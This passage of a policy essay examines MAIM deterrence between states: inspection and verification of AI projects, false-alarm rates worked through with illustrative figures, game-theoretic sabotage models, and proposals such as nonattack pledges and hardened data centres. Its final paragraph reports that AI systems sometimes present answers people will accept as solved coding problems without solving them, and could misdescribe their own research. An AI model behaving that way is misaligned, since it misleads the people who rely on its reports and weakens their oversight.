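Abecassis considers that dependence circular. To make a credible threat, a state must be able to see when its rival crosses the line, and he thinks it could see this only with the inspections that the threat is supposed to secure. He identifies one way out, in which the state threatens things it can already see, such as AI projects that are not dangerous or targets unrelated to AI, until the rival allows inspections. He calls this blackmail, says it seems to have no precedent, and warns that any transparency extracted this way would need the closest scrutiny.

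Hendrycks and Khoja don't address the circle directly, but they suggest how states could escape it. Deterrence would begin with the spying and sabotage that each country can manage alone and "mature into a system of international verification". They argue that governments will not rush to accept inspectors without a strong reason, and that mutual vulnerability would give them one. Wary rivals would also reject a voluntary halt unless they could detect and stop violations.

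This is plausible, because even an imprecise threat could persuade a rival to negotiate and accept a little transparency, which would make the next threat more accurate. But states would be relying on their worst information during the first stage, when they had the least experience of one another's signals. The nuclear precedent also suggests that this stage can last a long time. Hendrycks cited the Open Skies Treaty on the podcast as an example of rivals choosing openness, but President Eisenhower first proposed the idea in 1955 and governments signed the treaty in 1992, after the Cold War had ended. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that MAIM will hold for "some years" while states build something more stable.

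They also write that if a rival hardens its projects and ignores demands for transparency despite growing pressure, other states will have "ample confirmation" of its belligerent intentions. That inference is risky, as Iraq shows. Saddam Hussein's government obstructed UN inspectors during the 1990s, and many foreign officials concluded that it was hiding weapons. American investigators later found that he had wanted to keep Iran uncertain about what weapons he had.

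Refusing inspection is good evidence of danger only if harmless projects seldom refuse. Suppose 90 per cent of dangerous projects would turn inspectors away, but half of harmless ones would too, to protect commercial secrets or to avoid showing a potential attacker where to strike. If 2 per cent of all projects are dangerous, a refusal raises the probability that a particular project is dangerous from 2 per cent to only about 3.5 per cent. Inspections that protect secrets would make refusal more informative, because harmless projects would have less reason to refuse.

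### What better verification would achieve

Verification would help a great deal if it worked. Suppose inspections cut the rate of false alarms on harmless projects from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, while analysts still caught 90 per cent of real threats. Out of 1,000 assessments, 18 of the 20 real threats would set off an alarm, along with about 10 of the 980 harmless projects, down from 98.

| | False-alarm rate of 10% | False-alarm rate of 1% |
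|---|---|---|
| Assessments that end in an alarm | 11.6% | 2.8% |
| Alarms that concern harmless projects | about 84% | about 35% |
| Chance of at least one false alarm for a harmless project in 12 independent monthly checks | about 72% | about 11% |

A second independent alarm would now raise the probability of a real threat above 99 per cent, so a government that required two alarms before attacking would rarely attack by mistake. A government that acted on a single alarm would still hit a harmless project in about one of three attacks.

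Successful deterrence would also make the remaining alarms less trustworthy. If MAIM deterred nine out of ten dangerous projects, only 0.2 per cent of assessments would concern a real threat. Even with the better inspections, about 85 per cent of alarms would then be false. The number of mistaken attacks would stay at about 10 per 1,000 assessments, but officials who remembered how well deterrence had worked would have good reason to doubt any single alarm.

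The same figures can test the claim that MAIM is safer than an ordinary race. Suppose that without a doctrine, leaders act on only 5 per cent of alarms, because bombing or sabotaging a data centre seems outrageous to them. With poor information, they would attack about five harmless projects per 1,000 assessments. Now suppose that MAIM brings the better inspections but also makes sabotage more acceptable, so that leaders act on half of all alarms. They would again attack about five, because the tenfold improvement in information would only cancel out the tenfold increase in readiness to attack. These numbers are invented, and the real effects could favour either side, but Hendrycks and Khoja's argument requires the improvement in information to be larger than the increase in readiness to attack, or to come first.

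Hendrycks and Khoja describe research on verification since the MAIM paper as "early yet promising". They mention AI-assisted inspections of data centres and methods for confirming where AI chips are. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar judgement in more detail. It describes six largely independent ways to check large AI projects, including security features inside chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and protections for whistleblowers. It concludes that states could eventually use these methods to verify compliance, but that engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the technologies.

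A chip's location reveals little about what the chip is doing, so location checks alone would be unlikely to bring false alarms down to 1 per cent. Inspectors would need an agreed definition of how an intelligence recursion differs from ordinary AI-assisted research, and would then have to tell the two apart. They would also have to find undeclared projects.

Cheaper training could make that search harder. The same commenter on Delaney's Substack estimates that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, which would cut the cost of a billion-dollar training run to about $4 million in five years. A government could then hide a dangerous project at a secret site, and the commenter expects verification between adversaries to become too cumbersome to support intervention. Delaney thinks the stability of any MAIM arrangement "depends crucially on verification", because states that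 cannot confirm their rivals' compliance will feel pressure to break the agreement first. He recommends funding verification research whether or not one favours MAIM.

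## Later analyses and rival proposals for preventing a mistaken attack (2025 and 2026)

Hendrycks and Khoja assume that governments would attack rival AI projects whether or not anyone adopted MAIM. Four months before Hendrycks and Khoja's essay, Burdette and Demelash (2025) concluded in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They drew up a framework of the variables that make preventive war more or less likely, applied it to AGI and worked through three scenarios.

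RAND later published a revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. The newsletter Import AI quotes its four variables: the kind of power shift leaders expect, how well preventive measures would work, what they would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. An attack is most likely when leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and that these will come fast and last for whoever gets there first. A government can be wrong about any of these judgments, and a leader who mistakenly expects a decisive advantage has the same motive to attack as one who is right.

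Burdette and Demelash also find that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. In MAIM, the attacker is usually the country that is falling behind. If the leader is the more likely attacker, the typical mistake would be to think that a trailing project is about to catch up when it isn't.

Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes a board game about the AI race in which players behaved more as MAIM predicts. Governments that think they are losing sometimes use military force to stop the leader. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes crisis exercises that RAND ran, in which participants who believed in a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive American response. That response would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures, in which a sceptical official might catch a false alarm.

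### A game in which sabotage always pays

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the United States and China as players in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, although both would gain if they cooperated. Root finds that cooperation would produce the most economic growth but that the countries end up sabotaging each other. The payoffs below are invented to show how this happens, with the American payoff first.

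| | China holds back | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| United States sabotages | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Whatever China does, the United States gains one point by sabotaging, and the same is true for China. Neither needs to know anything about the other's AI to choose sabotage. Such a game has no false alarms because neither side waits for evidence of a threat, and better intelligence would not protect a harmless project. A change in the payoffs could protect it. If sabotage carried an expected penalty of more than one point, perhaps because the victim would retaliate, both sides would do better to hold back.

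Root adds "wonder weapons", repeated play and preemptive strikes to the game, and each makes it more dangerous by strengthening the incentive to compete. The result for repeated play is a little surprising, since in textbook versions of the game repetition often helps players cooperate by letting them punish betrayal later. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds growing risks that both countries share, such as misuse or misaligned AI.

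Root's result is compatible with Burdette and Demelash's, because quiet sabotage can be tempting even when war is unlikely. But none of this work measures how often an intelligence service would mistake a harmless AI project for a dangerous one. Burdette and Demelash reason from a theory of preventive war, Root's results depend on the payoffs he assumes, and players in an exercise know that nobody will die.

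### How much a government has to fear

The political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI would threaten nuclear powers much less than the MAIM proposal assumes. If he is right, a government would lose less by missing a threat, so it could be more skeptical of its alarms. His chapter appears in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a volume that RAND published in September 2025 with Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania.

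Fearon writes that an attacker trying to disarm a nuclear rival would have to destroy its submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles all at once. Thousands of steps would have to work the first time, with no realistic way to rehearse them. The defender could add decoys or choose its methods by flipping coins, whose outcomes no machine could predict without information it lacks. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a country from smuggling bombs across the border. He doubts that reaching AGI first could bring a military advantage large enough to justify "present-day panic".

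If he is right, and missing a real threat is no worse than attacking a harmless project, the threshold for attacking under the earlier decision rule rises from 10 to 50 per cent. A single alarm, at 15.5 per cent, would no longer justify an attack, but two independent alarms, at about 62 per cent, still would.

This would help only if leaders believed Fearon. Karl Mueller, a co-author of RAND's March 2025 commentary, writes in his own chapter of the volume that a state may attack because it fears a rival is about to gain a disarming advantage, even if no such advantage is possible. He therefore advises the leading country not to oversell AGI's military potential, but admits that companies seeking investment have strong reasons to oversell it. Import AI describes a related problem for people who advise governments, since explaining how powerful AI may become could make an attack more likely.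 The same worry applies to the MAIM paper, which argues that governments should take the prospect of superweapons seriously.

Mueller also doubts that China would want to attack. It might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, then steal the results and try to put them to better use. In that case, sabotage would interrupt research that China hoped to copy.

### Whether uncertainty restrains or alarms

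Two other chapters of the RAND and Perry World House volume disagree about how uncertainty affects governments. Sarah Kreps considers the years before AGI arrives the most dangerous, because states cannot judge one another's abilities or intentions. She compares them to the period from 1945 to 1962, when American and Soviet uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She proposes moving through the years before AGI faster and more openly.

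Speed would make a false alarm less likely but leave less time to check each one. In the earlier example, a harmless project's chance of at least one false alarm would fall from about 72 to about 47 per cent with six monthly checks instead of twelve. Kreps assumes that governments can observe test results, the scale of training and other signs of progress, but Arnold and the other critics of MAIM doubt this.

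Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who study arms control, expect uncertainty to restrain states, because a country that cannot tell how large its lead is, or how long it will last, has less reason to risk exploiting it. This seems right for the leading country, but the same uncertainty about the size of the gap may give the country behind a reason to act before the gap grows.

Vaynman and Volpe are more pessimistic about inspections. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, where civilian and military uses look almost identical and are so widespread in the economy that inspectors would learn far more than a state could safely reveal. Nuclear inspectors could visit a power plant without learning much about the host's conventional forces, but an inspector who examined a leading AI model closely enough to establish its purpose might see algorithms, training data and military plans.

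One proposal is for a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisable, for instance with digital watermarks, distinctive hardware or separate networks. This might stop a rival from mistaking a delivery drone for a weapon. It would do less to prevent the false alarms that concern critics of MAIM, because a commercial laboratory could begin an intelligence recursion without building anything military, so the absence of a military watermark would not show that its work was safe.

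Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, is more hopeful about frontier systems. He suggests accounting for what most of the advanced chips in a country are doing, so that governments can shrink the unexplained remainder, which he calls "dark compute". An analyst would then have fewer chips to worry about, though a large amount of dark compute could itself raise an alarm.

### Promising not to attack

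Mazarr published his alternative to MAIM, Resilient Equilibrium, in early 2026. Under it, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress, and each would show restraint in using new AI-based capabilities. The United States would also gather as much intelligence as it could on foreign AI, keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind, and make its society and AI industry resilient to attacks. Mazarr says there is too little trust for promises to solve the problem, but he thinks they would give the two countries something to build on. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, the countries' leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks.

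A promise not to sabotage a rival's AI does not cover how a state would use its own. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine whether the United States could credibly promise not to use powerful AI to destroy another state's sovereignty. Hendrycks and Khoja say that states cannot trust one another with superintelligence, and Patell and Guest criticise them for not considering whether a state could earn some of that trust.

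In their model, a worried state loses *c* if it starts a preventive conflict and a larger amount, *V*, if it waits and its rival dominates it. If *q* is the probability of being dominated, attacking is the better choice when

*q* > *c*/*V*.

Suppose domination would be ten times as bad as the conflict, so that the threshold is 10 per cent. China is in danger only if three things are true: decisive dominance is possible, the United States is on course to achieve it, and the United States would use it against China. If China gives each a 50 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, *q* is 12.5 per cent and China attacks. An American pledge that lowers the last figure to 30 per cent brings *q* down to 7.5 per cent, and China waits. If China were already certain of the first two, the same pledge would lower *q* only from 50 to 30 per cent, and China would still attack. These figures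 are invented to illustrate why Patell and Guest think restraint is easier to demonstrate when rivals are unsure.

A pledge has to hold even when a government would gain by breaking it. In one version of the model, an aggressive government keeps its pledge only if it would lose at least as much by breaking it as it would gain from dominance, and that gain might be very large. The officials who made the pledge may also have left office before it is tested.

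A government's promise also might not cover what foreign analysts are watching. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, the company behind the Go-playing program AlphaGo, as an extension of American state power. A commercial project could cause alarm even if the US government had nothing to do with it.

Patell and Guest also consider automatic penalties, such as cutting the power to important military data centres if there is evidence of an American first strike. They warn that such a system could produce "disastrous false positives" unless somebody could override it, but an override would let a dominant country escape the penalty. In an automatic system, the false alarm would come from a sensor or a forged signal instead of an intelligence report, and there might be no official like Petrov to doubt it.

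### Preparing to be wrong

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose a strategy that relies less on a rival's promises and is inspired by the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. The United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter whatever AI-enabled military capabilities its rivals produce, without trying to win the race to AGI or slow it down.

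This would not help American intelligence understand what Chinese laboratories are doing, but it would make misjudging them less dangerous. A country that expects to survive a rival's breakthrough can wait for a second report. Fearon thinks that nuclear weapons already give the great powers much of this security, whereas Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to prepare for the particular capabilities that AI might add. This approach is weakest against a breakthrough that nobody has prepared for, which is also the kind a nervous government is most likely to imagine.

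### Whether protecting data centres calms a rival

Mazarr disagrees most sharply with Hendrycks and Khoja about protecting AI projects from attack. Mazarr would hide, disperse, harden and duplicate parts of the American AI industry so that no rival could hope to cripple it with a first strike. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid hardening that could look like "a drastic escalation", because they expect an opaque and heavily fortified race to cause panic. They also see an advantage in the expense of hardening, since a country determined to race would have to divert money from research to defences.

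The earlier decision rule can accommodate both arguments. Let *s* be the chance that an attack on a dangerous project succeeds. If *M* is again the loss from missing a real threat and *F* the loss from attacking a harmless project, a government should attack when the probability *p* of a real threat satisfies

*p* > *F*/(*F* + *sM*).

With *M* nine times *F*, the thresholds are as follows.

| Chance that an attack succeeds | Probability of a real threat needed to justify it |
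|---|---|
| 100% | 10% |
| 50% | about 18% |
| 10% | about 53% |

This supports Mazarr. A single alarm at 15.5 per cent would justify attacking an unprotected project but not one whose defences would defeat half of all attacks.

Hendrycks and Khoja object that the defences will also change *p*. Suppose that dangerous projects are four times as likely as harmless ones to fortify themselves. A government that sees fortifications as well as an alarm should then raise its estimate of *p* from 15.5 to about 42 per cent. That is above the 18 per cent threshold for moderate defences, so they would not prevent an attack on a harmless project. Very strong defences would prevent one, because their threshold is about 53 per cent. If every large data centre had similar protection, fortifications would not be evidence of intent, and Mazarr's argument would hold even for moderate defences.

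However, strong defences take time to build, and a rival that expects its chances of success to fall from 100 to 10 per cent has a reason to attack before they are finished. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, before it began operating. Iran made its Fordow enrichment plant much harder to destroy by building it inside a mountain. This deepened foreign suspicion when the site became public in 2009, and American aircraft bombed the plant in 2025.

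Defences are less effective against attacks that require almost no resources. Mueller points out in his chapter that a state has little reason not to try such an attack, even if it will probably fail. Concrete and missile defences might therefore prevent an air strike while hackers kept trying to get in.

Mueller doesn't side fully with either camp. He writes that a state cannot maximise both the protection that deters rivals and the vulnerability that reassures them. But most ways of protecting an AI industry add little offensive power, and he sees no drawback in getting better at identifying who carried out a cyberattack. Hendrycks and Khoja could answer that rivals fear the AI itself, so even purely defensive measures protect a potential weapon.

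Some measures on Mazarr's list, such as spare power equipment and backup copies of a model, make an attack less useful without concealing anything. Others, such as secret or scattered sites, make it harder for a rival to see that a project is harmless. Mazarr wants the United States to know as much as possible about Chinese AI while concealing parts of its own. If China did the same, each country would be hiding information the other needs to tell whether a project is a threat. His plan would be more consistent if it favoured spare equipment and backups over secrecy.

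Mazarr can accept well-protected AI projects on both sides because he expects superintelligence to develop gradually, at different speeds in different fields. He also expects many of its benefits to take years to turn into real power, so no single moment would let one country dominate the rest. Wildeford and Delaney thought gradual progress would make it hard to know when to attack, but this matters much less if both countries have given up attacking.

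If progress is sudden, the same strategy could fail badly. A well-defended laboratory might complete an intelligence recursion while its rivals kept their promises or found they could no longer stop it. The strategy would have produced few false alarms but missed a real threat, with disastrous results. Mazarr replies that his strategy has "shock absorbers". These would help against cyberattacks or engineered diseases, but his reply covers a bid for total dominance only if Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence survives.

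He also concedes that leaders who expected sudden, decisive advantages might act on that belief even if it was wrong. He writes that neither Washington nor Beijing seems to think this way so far.

### What outsiders can see

Large data centres are easy to find. According to Brundage, governments could also locate the most advanced chips, as long as chipmaking stays expensive and concentrated in a few companies.

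Knowing what the computers are doing is much harder. Brundage thinks outwardly visible signs alone probably could not distinguish civilian from military computing, or authorised from unauthorised work. Public test scores, one of the signs Kreps relies on, have also become less informative, because the leading laboratories have stronger models than the ones they have released.

The most important sign for MAIM is how much AI research runs without people, and even a laboratory's internal records might be misleading about that. Brundage writes that AI systems sometimes produce what they expect people to accept as the solution to a coding problem without having solved it. If they described their own research in the same way, a foreign spy who stole the reports but not the data needed to check them could conclude that the laboratory was much closer to an intelligence recursion than it was.
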